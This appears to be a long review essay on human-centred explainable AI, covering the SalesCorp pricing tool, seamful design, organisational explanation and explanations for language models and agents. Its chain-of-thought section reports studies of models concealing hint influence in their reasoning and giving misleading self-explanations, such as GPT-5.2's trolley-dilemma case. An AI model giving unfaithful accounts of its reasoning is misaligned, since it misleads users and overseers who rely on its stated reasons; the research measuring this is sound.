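In 2000, the computer scientist Mark Ackerman described a "sociotechnical gap" between what people need socially and what a system can support technically. People's dealings with each other are fluid and full of exceptions, whereas software is rigid. A seller might lower a price because the client once did the company a favour, and no developer could have listed every such favour in advance. Ackerman thought that designers would never close the gap permanently. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) proposes mapping the gap to find where best to bridge it.

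The researchers developed their framework at a large technology company, which they call SalesCorp. The company had spent $5 million on Kuro, an AI system that recommended prices for deals typically worth between $500,000 and $2 million. Kuro was 90 per cent accurate and showed the top three factors behind each price, along with a confidence score. Only 10 per cent of the sellers used it, and of those, 2 per cent found it useful.

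In a first workshop, 28 employees listed 19 topics that might matter and cut them to six, three technical and three social. The researchers then used these six topics to investigate what was wrong with Kuro.

| Topic | What the team asked | What it learned about Kuro |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where did the data come from, and how did someone collect it? | The company claimed to use more than 50,000 data points |
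| Model | What can it do and not do? | Outside suppliers kept some of its workings secret |
| Explanations | How does the system produce them? | It gave three factors and a confidence score |
| Trust | How much do people rely on it? | Newer sellers found it "godlike" and avoided it because they felt unable to disagree, while experienced sellers thought they knew better |
| Actionability | What do people need in order to act on an explanation? | Sellers didn't know what to do with the numbers, and asked teammates instead |
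| Values | Do the organisation's incentives suit the people who work there? | Overruling a price led to audits, and sellers thought the technical staff wanted to automate their jobs |

In a second workshop, participants chose questions for each topic. The researchers had brought new questionnaires, but employees objected to doing extra work before the company had made full use of its existing documents. So the team turned to forms such as "datasheets", which describe where a dataset came from, and "model cards", which describe what a model can do. Even some of these were too long, and one developer said that completing a 36-item form on explanations was "too much trouble for too little value". Where suppliers would not answer, the team left the form blank and treated the blank as a finding.

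The 28 people in the workshops were engineers, product managers, data scientists, designers, researchers and executives. None was a seller, so the sellers who had given up on Kuro did not choose the six topics. The study did include sellers through interviews, card exercises and later design sessions, and the solution came from sellers saying they wanted to know what their colleagues had done.

The researchers first tried this with a shared spreadsheet, linked from the sellers' chat channel. For each borderline price, a seller entered the case number, whether they had accepted Kuro's advice, and a tweet-length reason. The spreadsheet had over 400 entries within a week, and sellers started voting for the comments they found useful. Use of Kuro rose from 10 to 42 per cent. SalesCorp then built the record into Kuro, beside the recommended price, and use rose to 87 per cent.

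This is much better evidence for social transparency than the interviews. Sellers had to leave their usual software to fill in a spreadsheet, and they probably would not have done so 400 times in a week if it were useless. However, Ehsan and colleagues measured how many sellers engaged with Kuro, not whether they set better prices. They give no figures for deals won, profit, or how often sellers accepted a bad recommendation.

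Greater use of Kuro could have helped or harmed the company. Suppose Kuro recommends 1,000 prices, 900 of them right, and everyone who uses it accepts its recommendations. If use rises from 10 to 87 per cent, clients receive 783 right prices through Kuro instead of 90, and 87 wrong ones instead of 10. This is an improvement only if sellers working alone would have been wrong more than a tenth of the time. The record may also have helped sellers catch some of the 87 mistakes, but that claim needs testing.

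As at the firewall company, some of the rise in use might have come from the attention people got. People at SalesCorp took part in interviews and design sessions for a year, and no comparison team there got that attention without the record.

The framework's second case, in mental health, did not reach deployment. Clinicians at a large health system in the north-eastern United States reviewed a prototype that looked for signs of illness in Facebook posts that patients had agreed to share. The researchers interviewed 13 clinicians and held focus groups with 13. The clinicians doubted that posts reflect a patient's real life, and expected patients to censor themselves once they knew who was reading. They also imagined seeing that a patient was getting worse but being unable to act, a problem that even an accurate description of the model would not have solved.

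The clinicians wanted to know what their colleagues had done. A therapist who sees a warning that the psychiatrist apparently ignored can't tell whether the psychiatrist missed it or had a good reason not to act on it. Ehsan and colleagues suggest adding the AI's findings to the patient's health record along with notes from team meetings. They did not test this, and it would show private posts to more people.

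Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to move beyond explanation, accept that mapping the gap may help researchers find social and technical tensions more systematically. But they call human-centred XAI "reformist" and doubt that better mapping can save a framework they consider fundamentally paradoxical. The SalesCorp case partly supports both sides. Mapping the gap led to a tool that people used, but they changed their behaviour because of news from their colleagues rather than a better explanation of the model.

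*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) applies Ackerman's idea to systems that help doctors make decisions. It warns that a system with explanations might not narrow the gap any more than one without them, or than clinicians' ordinary reasoning. The same comparison would be worth making at SalesCorp, where sellers might have got most of the benefit from a shared spreadsheet of past deals, without Kuro and its $5 million.

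### Showing users where a system fails to fit

Colleagues can usually warn only about problems that one of them has already met. In *Seamful XAI*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022) want designers to look for problems before anyone gets hurt. A seam is a mismatch between what a system's designers assumed and the conditions in which people use it. Designers normally try to hide seams to make a product feel smooth, but Ehsan and colleagues would reveal those that users can do something about.

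The usual illustration is a map of the Wi-Fi in a home. Someone who assumes the signal reaches everywhere will blame the laptop when a call drops in the kitchen. With a map of the dead zones, they would know to take the call in the hall, even though the map does not improve the signal.

In the AI version, a bank's system rejects Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. Nadia, the loan officer, checks the factors behind the decision and finds nothing odd. The bank last updated the system in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three active loans. New regulations in 2021 allowed five, and Ahmed has four. A chart could accurately show that his loans counted against him, but Nadia also needs to know that the system's limit is out of date. She could then ask for a manual review.

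The map and the outdated limit are useful because they show where the system makes mistakes. Suppose the system rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom have four or five loans, and it is wrong about 30 of those 50 and right about everyone else. An officer who knows about the old limit can review those 50 files and find all 30 mistakes. An officer who has read only that "the system may be out of date" and reviews 50 files at random will find one or two mistakes on average.

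The method for finding seams has three steps:

1. **Imagine a breakdown.** The team asks what could go wrong once people use the system. Loan officers might accept every refusal without thinking, for example.
2. **Work out how to cause it.** Team members play the villain and ask what they would do to make the breakdown happen. They go through six stages of the system's life, from collecting data to updates and maintenance, and look for assumptions that could fail. They then write each seam as a difference between expectation and reality, such as "We expected the system to follow current lending rules, but the rules can change between updates."
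3. **Decide what to show.** A seam goes on a card for the user if it helps them act on the AI's advice, contest it, or adapt it in a way the designers had not planned. The team hides the rest.

The villain's role comes from a technique used in fields such as nuclear engineering, where people work out how to cause a failure so they can prevent it. Participants in the study enjoyed this part most. Several said technologists tend to jump to solutions, and that trying to cause harm made them think about the problem first.

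### Forty-three people look for seams

Ehsan and colleagues wrote the story of Nadia and Ahmed with the help of six loan officers, then tried the method on 43 people. Five were loan officers and four were data scientists who specialised in lending. The others included researchers, designers, product managers and experts in AI ethics. The team chose the participants from 258 volunteers, favouring those who gave detailed examples from their own work. Before they began, participants saw a worked example and four ready-made breakdowns. Each session lasted about 65 minutes.

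Together the participants wrote 85 seams and chose to show 47. Of these, 35 concerned what happens after a system goes into use, such as credit reports that contradict each other or updates that fall behind policy. Every participant found at least one seam, though only one of them had known anything about the approach beforehand.

Participants also applied the method to their own fields. One described an airline's pricing algorithm built on pre-pandemic data. The participant thought travel agents who knew this would neither trust its prices blindly nor reject them all. Others discussed an AI system trained on North American data to plan cancer radiotherapy. In South Asia, doctors often give higher doses in fewer sessions because of power cuts and broken machines, so a doctor there would have good reason to adjust the system's plans.

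These results show that people can learn the method in about an hour, but they are weaker evidence that it works. Participants found only two seams each, even though the researchers had already supplied examples. The lending system was imaginary, so nobody could check whether a seam was real or whether everyone had missed a worse one. Some seams, such as "skewed data", were too vague to help a loan officer choose which files to check. No loan officer used a card to decide on an application.

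The participants praised the method, but they were keen volunteers talking to its inventors. Ehsan and colleagues again call their findings formative and ask for longer studies of how seams affect users. A fairly cheap test would be to give loan officers old applications whose correct outcomes the bank now knows. Some officers would get a card about a specific seam, some a general warning and some nothing, and the researchers would count the mistakes each group caught.

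Participants wanted to know how many decisions each seam affects, because a seam that distorts 35 per cent of decisions deserves attention before one that distorts 10 per cent. They also wanted the card to recommend an action, much as hospital staff in the nurse-scheduling study had asked what to do with the uncertainty on their screens.

### Who decides what to hide?

Every system hides something, and a screen that showed every weakness would be unreadable. *PatchLens* (2026) cites this point from earlier work on seamful design and concludes that designers have to choose what to show and what to hide. Whether hiding a weakness is dishonest therefore depends on who chooses to hide it and why.

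Ehsan and colleagues suggest that a team with too many useful seams could rank them partly by how well they fit the company's business goals. This is risky because the bank might hide the outdated loan limit to avoid complaints, and Nadia needs to see that seam most. Participants expected this kind of conflict, for instance between a product team that wants to launch and an ethics team that wants to warn people. They proposed that teams agree on their goals before they start, but this would not protect Ahmed. The cards are for the loan officer, so Ahmed may never learn that the limit was wrong. The bank could at least keep a record for auditors of the hidden seams and its reasons for hiding them.

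Removing a seam is often the best option. For example, correcting a wrong limit is better than adding a card about it. Participants liked that the method also produces a list of things to fix. Cards make the most sense for lasting problems, such as flaws in a model that regulations prevent a bank from updating quickly.

*Sensible AI* (2022) recommends seamful design because people tend to accept a system's output automatically when the system is effortless to use. The paper borrows from research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents, partly because their staff are reluctant to accept simple explanations. It suggests that a system showing a doctor its predicted diagnosis could prompt her to look at similar patients who turned out to have something else. Like the Wi-Fi map, this prompt is useful because it concerns the case in front of her instead of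 AI in general.

### Explanation as a job for the organisation

Research on how people organise work has arrived at a similar view of explanation. In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) of Ruhr University Bochum compares guidelines for AI with older principles of socio-technical design. Eight of these principles came from a study that checked them against 306 problems in 13 cases, from hospitals to factories, only one of which involved AI. Herrmann revises them and adds that other people, as well as the system, should help explain what an AI does. Users should also be able to find out whose interests influenced its design, which a chart of the model's inputs would not show.

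Much research on human-centred AI considers one person at one screen, while some considers society as a whole. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) thinks organisations, the level between them, get too little attention, and calls including them "keeping the organization in the loop". The chapter draws ten patterns from two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which AI forecasts when a machine will need repair. Specialists interpret the forecasts together, then change how they work and refine the rules for improving the system.

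A technician and a data scientist might need each other to understand an AI's warning. Suppose the AI warns that a pump is about to fail because its vibration has changed. The technician knows that somebody moved the pump yesterday, and the data scientist knows that the training data included no pumps that had been moved. Neither could explain the warning alone, but together they can see that it may be a false alarm.

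Herrmann presents the patterns as options, not as best practice. A company can restrict itself to AI that has proved reliable, or it can use less reliable AI and have people supervise it closely. The second option gives people more opportunity to use and develop their skills, but it takes more effort, and managers will need convincing that it is worthwhile. As with social transparency and seams, the case studies describe how organisations can arrange the work. To show that joint interpretation leads to better repairs, researchers would have to count missed failures and needless repairs with and without it.

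Herrmann also gives a reason to be careful with formal records. Employees follow management's rules only as far as the rules become part of everyday practice, and they share much of what they know in informal conversation. SalesCorp's sellers used to walk over to a teammate's desk to ask about a price. A teammate who would admit to guessing in that conversation might not want the guess kept in a permanent log beside their name and photograph. If a company made comments compulsory, it could easily get many entries that say only "agreed with recommendation".

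These conversations also spread trust in AI. Herrmann notes that one person may trust an AI because they trust a colleague who trusts it, and the people in the pricing interviews said much the same. This is sensible if the colleague has checked the system, but the colleague may only be relying on someone else.

Most of the evidence that organisations would use these methods comes from projects run by the people who devised them. Other researchers have adopted the ideas. *PatchLens*, for example, extends seamful design from the deployment of AI to the inside of a model. But citations don't show that any hospital or bank has changed its software. The employees at SalesCorp, who had a real system to repair, turned down new questionnaires and shortened the old ones. They paid for changes to Kuro only after a shared spreadsheet showed that sellers wanted them.

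## Whether explanation still makes sense for language models and agents

A record of colleagues' decisions works even if nobody can see inside the AI. This advantage grew once people started using large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl argued that ordinary users can't inspect such a model and couldn't use what they found if they did, so researchers should explain the system around it.

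Ehsan and Riedl begin with a relative of Ehsan's, to whom they give the pseudonym Nadeem. In February 2023 Nadeem was in high school and wanted ChatGPT to summarise books and papers for his homework. To test this, Ehsan and Riedl asked it to summarise one of their own papers. The summary was fluent, but ChatGPT had made up the authors' names and the conference. It had also added a cultural dimension to their framework that was not in the paper, and Ehsan almost missed the mistake even though the work was his own.

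By then, OpenAI had published research on what activates individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates neuron #2142 would help Nadeem with his homework. They would judge an explanation by its "actionability", meaning what a person can do with it, such as changing the input, contesting a decision or learning when not to rely on the system.

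### What people can open in 2026

The claim about access is now weaker than the claim about usefulness. Ehsan and Riedl were writing about services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which run on company servers and don't let outsiders inspect their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But anyone can now download many capable models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 of them, including one with 685 billion parameters and two whose developers also published the training data and code. A laboratory with enough hardware could study these models from the inside, but Young sent them questions through an online service and read the replies.

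Research into how models work internally has also advanced. Afroogh and colleagues, otherwise severe critics of XAI, say that developers use it to correct mistakes, detect harmful requests and steer a model's behaviour, though it still gives only partial explanations. Nadeem may unknowingly benefit by getting a better model, but the research still gives him no way to tell whether the summary in front of him is right.

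Another language model could perhaps translate the technical findings for him. The experiment by Truss and colleagues comes closest to testing this, but GPT-5.6 Sol worked from a picture of each chart and some background notes, without examining the model behind the chart. The charts mostly described models with named inputs, such as a patient's age, whereas a neuron in a language model has no label. The participants were also not typical laypeople, since 59 per cent said they used XAI tools at least once a week. About 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust was associated with the rise in how well people felt they understood, and that feeling is a poor guide to actual understanding.

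So Ehsan and Riedl's doubt about usefulness still looks right for people like Nadeem. For language models, they suggest finding out whether a question is likely to get a reliable answer. Software could split the question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. In Nadeem's case, it might ask who wrote the paper and where it appeared. If the answers contradict the title page, he has a good reason to doubt the rest of the summary. Ehsan and Riedl cite Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in which such questions made people better at judging whether to trust an answer. Some systems also search for documents before the language model writes, and a user can read those documents even if the model is opaque.

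These are useful checks, but they would tell Nadeem that the summary is unreliable without telling him why the model invented a third dimension.

### Reasons that never consult the model

Ehsan and Riedl also defend generated rationales, such as those for *Frogger*, which are presented as reasons but produced without consulting the model. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor to compare these rationales with the explanations people give of themselves without access to their own brain processes. Others can still work with people using such explanations, so Ehsan and Riedl think an explanation from outside the model may also contain something a person can act on.

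People can also be wrong about why they did something. Afroogh and colleagues point out that someone may say they chose a seat for its comfort or the light when the real cause was which hand they favour. Questions and corrections from others can expose such mistakes in people, but an AI system often gets no such feedback, so the comparison with people is less reassuring than it sounds.

A false reason can also be as easy to act on as a true one. If a bank tells an applicant that her balance was too low, she can save for a year and apply again. If the model actually rejected her because of her age, the year of saving won't have helped her application. Actionability is therefore a good test only if it includes whether the action works, which depends on what the model does. An explanation has to be right about the part the person relies on, even if it doesn't describe every calculation.

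### Reasons that language models give for their own answers

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This differs from a *Frogger* rationale because the model takes its own earlier text as input, so the reasoning can influence the answer. Whether it does is another matter. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the two possibilities with a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A:

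faithful: P → C → A

shortcut: P → A

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often continue to write "performative" reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. This is like a student copying an answer from a friend and then filling in the working. The working may be enough to reach the answer, but the student didn't need it. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it.

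Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to one option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the remark:

acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning admits the hint's influence ÷ all switches caused by the hint

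In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Young tested 12 downloadable models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The models mentioned the influence of a user's opinion in only 53.9 per cent of cases, which is worrying because people routinely tell a chatbot what they think before asking it a question.

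Users who read only the final answer may see even less than these figures suggest. In a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young interprets this as models recognising the influence and systematically suppressing it, but final answers may also omit the hint simply because they are shorter.

The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A single faithfulness score would also hide differences between types of hint. In Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

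### Do these reasons help anyone predict the model?

A model's explanation can leave out one influence and still be informative about the others. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They also thought hint tests would become less useful because better models will no longer be misled by the hints.

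Suppose that a model says a 45-year-old man with chest pain doesn't have heart disease, and explains why. An observer then has to guess what it will say about a similar patient who is 65. If the model's answer depends on age, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. Mayne and colleagues had five other language models make such guesses with and without the explanation, and calculated how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

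gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of mistakes that the explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent is a gain of 25 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations were informative but left most of the mistakes in place.

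Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. The researchers then swapped the men and the women, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight. In most cases, though, misleading explanations were not especially associated with characteristics such as sex or race. In the income task they were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, so Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble putting complicated criteria into words.

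The observers were language models, which may pick up clues that people miss. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) included human participants, who saw GPT-4's answer to a question such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car and then had to guess its answer about a sports car. Explanations made people's guesses more accurate. When Hong and Roth used language models as judges, reasons written after the answer helped about as much as a chain of thought.

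These results support part of Ehsan and Riedl's defence, since an explanation doesn't have to be strictly faithful to help someone anticipate a system. But Mayne and colleagues also compared each model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. The *Frogger* explanations came from a separate network, so the evidence favours explanations that draw on the model itself over those that only imitate what a person would say.

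Even a good average gain does little to help an applicant who wants to contest a decision, because she gets one explanation and can't tell whether it is one of the misleading ones. To find out, she would have to change details in her application and see whether the model behaves as the explanation implies, which banks don't usually allow.

### The case for experts instead of explanations

Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the field should stop offering post-hoc explanations to end users and have experts verify AI systems instead. They compare this to medicine. Doctors have safely given people paracetamol for decades without fully understanding its mechanism, because trials showed that it works. Patients don't understand the pharmacology either, but they trust their doctor. Similarly, people could rely on an AI's output because a specialist they trust has checked it, which Afroogh and colleagues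 call a "reliance-trust chain".

They think an explanation of a complex model can't be both truthful and useful. A deep explanation describes the model's calculations accurately but overwhelms the user. A superficial one is easy to understand but leaves things out or makes things up.

This confuses two faults, being incomplete and being false. "With $14,000 in your account, we would have approved this application" leaves out nearly everything about the bank's model, but it can still be exactly true, and the bank can check it by rerunning the model with the new balance. The explanation is also easy to understand, and the bank can print its limits alongside it.

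Afroogh and colleagues add a more formal argument about proxy models, the simpler models that methods such as LIME use to describe an opaque one:

1. Call the opaque model M₁ and the proxy that explains it M₂.
2. If M₂ matches M₁ completely, M₁ was interpretable all along and nobody needed the proxy.
3. If M₂ matches M₁ only partly, people need a further model, M₃, to explain how the two are related.
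4. M₃ faces the same choice, so the explanations either become unnecessary or go on for ever.

This argument is a dilemma with an infinite regress on one side. They liken it to Russell's paradox in set theory, but nothing in the argument refers to itself. The regress also depends on step 3, which is doubtful. To use a partial explanation, people need to know how often and where it goes wrong, which they can measure. For example, a bank can run M₁ and M₂ on the same 1,000 applicants and count the disagreements without needing an M₃ to explain the count.

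The better objection is that a high overall rate of agreement between proxy and model can hide failures in the cases that matter. Afroogh and colleagues note that proxies tend to be least accurate near a model's decision boundary, among the borderline cases where people most want an explanation. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 applicants are clear cases and 100 are borderline. If the proxy agrees with the model on 99 per cent of the clear cases and 70 per cent of the borderline ones, it agrees on 96 per cent overall. But a borderline applicant would have a 30 per cent chance of getting an explanation for a decision the model did not make. The bank should therefore publish the agreement rate for borderline applicants.

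None of this affects a proxy-free explanation. For example, the SalesCorp record shows what sellers did, and a card about an outdated loan limit gives a fact about the system's history. Afroogh and colleagues limit their paper to post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust and place human-centred perspectives outside its scope, yet they expect "reformist" HCXAI to face the same paradox. Their programme also includes "User-Sensible AI", which would adapt systems to particular communities, so they share the human-centred concern with who the user is.

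### What happens to the right to object

Expert verification is a good way to find out whether a system works. Reviews have found that explanations do little to improve people's accuracy, and a controlled test can catch a bad diagnostic system before it reaches patients. Afroogh and colleagues are also right that an expert who endorses an unfaithful explanation makes it more misleading.

Verification is less helpful to the person a decision goes against. Suppose experts find that a loan model is right about 95 of every 100 applicants. A refused applicant who believes she is one of the other five can't use that finding to contest the decision, because it applies equally to every applicant. She needs to know what counted against her. Afroogh and colleagues say that a system that was always right would need no explanation in practice, but even a correctly refused applicant may want to know what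 to change.

Loan decisions are also harder to verify than drugs. A trial can follow patients who took the drug and patients who didn't, but a bank normally learns only whether the people it approved repaid. The experts can't easily show that a refusal was wrong, since the applicant never had the chance to repay.

It also matters who picks the experts. If the bank does, the applicant has to trust someone her opponent hired. Afroogh and colleagues concede that verification could create bottlenecks, let powerful interests capture the process through professional gatekeeping, and divide people with access to certified experts from people without it. They recommend diverse, transparent panels that the community can take part in.

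A right to an independent expert would give the applicant more power than a panel would. But her expert would want to know which inputs the bank used, where it set the cut-off and what would have changed the result. Verification in an individual dispute therefore requires much of the information that an explanation would have given her. The expert may understand a more technical explanation, which is a reason to offer one but not to withhold the simple one from the applicant.

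Checking every output of a general chatbot is impractical. For example, no certified specialist will check Nadeem's homework, although his teacher may notice the third dimension.

### What agents add

The HCXAI workshop at CHI 2026 was about AI agents, which often carry out their steps with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Its organisers wanted users to understand the chain of actions an agent could trigger, the risks, and why a response takes so long.

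Suppose someone asks an agent for a refundable flight to Lisbon that arrives before noon and costs under €200. The agent searches several sites, compares prices, fills in forms and pays. If each of 20 steps has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and one mistake spoils the result, the task will succeed only about 67 per cent of the time. An explanation of the last step might be that the agent chose the cheapest flight on its list, but the mistake may have come ten steps earlier, when the agent left refundable fares off that list.

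Afroogh and colleagues think post-hoc explanations are even less suitable for agents, since an agent may choose different tools in a different order each time. They call for tamper-resistant logs and rules that the system enforces while it runs. But a log is also good material for an explanation. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn it into a report that a user can read. Their software divides the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, a language model judges whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and whether anything in the log supports it. Fixed rules then reject any judgement that doesn't point to a specific entry and compare the rest. In simplified form, the results for the flight would be:

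| Does the agent act as if the fare is refundable? | Does the log contain evidence that it is? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Grounded |
| Yes | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | Missed evidence |
| No | No | Genuine gap |

The traveller would learn from an "ungrounded" result that the agent paid without confirming that she could get her money back. She could act on that without knowing anything about the agent's language model.

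Vineis and colleagues collected 548 logs from three agents that answered questions. For a sample of 32 logs, they compared the software's reports with ones that people had written from the same logs. They counted a requirement as wrong if any detail was wrong. The software's reports correctly captured an average of 90, 84 and 64 per cent of the requirements for the three agents. For the agent with the 90 per cent score, a language model that filled in the whole report in one go correctly captured 7.5 per cent. When asked to explain the raw logs directly, the language model produced no usable explanation for 99 of the 548, even after 20 attempts, partly because some logs were too long for it.

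This makes the explanation faithful to what the agent did, but not necessarily to why the model chose to do it. The method also doesn't check whether the final answer is correct. The agents in the experiment only answered questions, and evaluators rated the explanations without having to use them to prevent or repair damage.

The traveller also needs to hear about the missing evidence before the payment, while she can still stop the purchase. If the agent asked for approval at all 20 steps, she would probably start to agree automatically, as people did when their browser asked about every cookie. It would make more sense to ask only before steps that are expensive or impossible to undo.

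*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), a paper for the CHI workshop, observes that agents involve less back-and-forth than ordinary chat. It proposes that agents explain what they are doing, how uncertain they are and how they coordinate with other systems. Users would decide when to see each kind of explanation. This would spare them constant interruptions, but a user who turned off every explanation would miss the warning about the fare, so some warnings should probably stay on.

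Companies face the problem on a larger scale. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which draws on interviews with AI governance experts, describes "agent sprawl", where staff create agents faster than the company can track them. The paper offers a prototype "Agentic AI Card" to document agents. These companies may most urgently need to know which agents they have and what each one is allowed to do.

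### Explanation as a conversation

People increasingly ask for explanations in the middle of a conversation. Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that timing, tone and what the person said earlier are part of the explanation. They illustrate this with invented scenarios based on earlier research.

Margaret, who is 72, uses a health-monitoring app. It tells her to discuss something with her doctor, and when she asks what she said to prompt this, it lists her average blood pressure and a "medication adherence score" of 61 per cent. The figures are accurate, but they confuse her, and she says nothing at her next appointment. Kimi, a student, gets the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times, but it doesn't address the mistake she keeps making. A good human tutor would have asked what she was thinking. A follow-up question might have helped in both cases,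 whereas a more faithful explanation would not have.

Conversation can also make a bad explanation more convincing. David tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. It recommends a destination, and when he asks why, it replies that it prioritised family-friendly parks because of what he said. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether his preferences influenced the choice or whether the assistant picked the place for another reason and then searched the conversation for a justification.

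If the assistant can also book the trip, David has more reason to ask why it recommended that destination. A log could show whether it looked for parks before making the recommendation. To find out whether mentioning the child affected the recommendation, someone would have to repeat the request several times without mentioning the child, because the assistant might choose a different destination on each run anyway.
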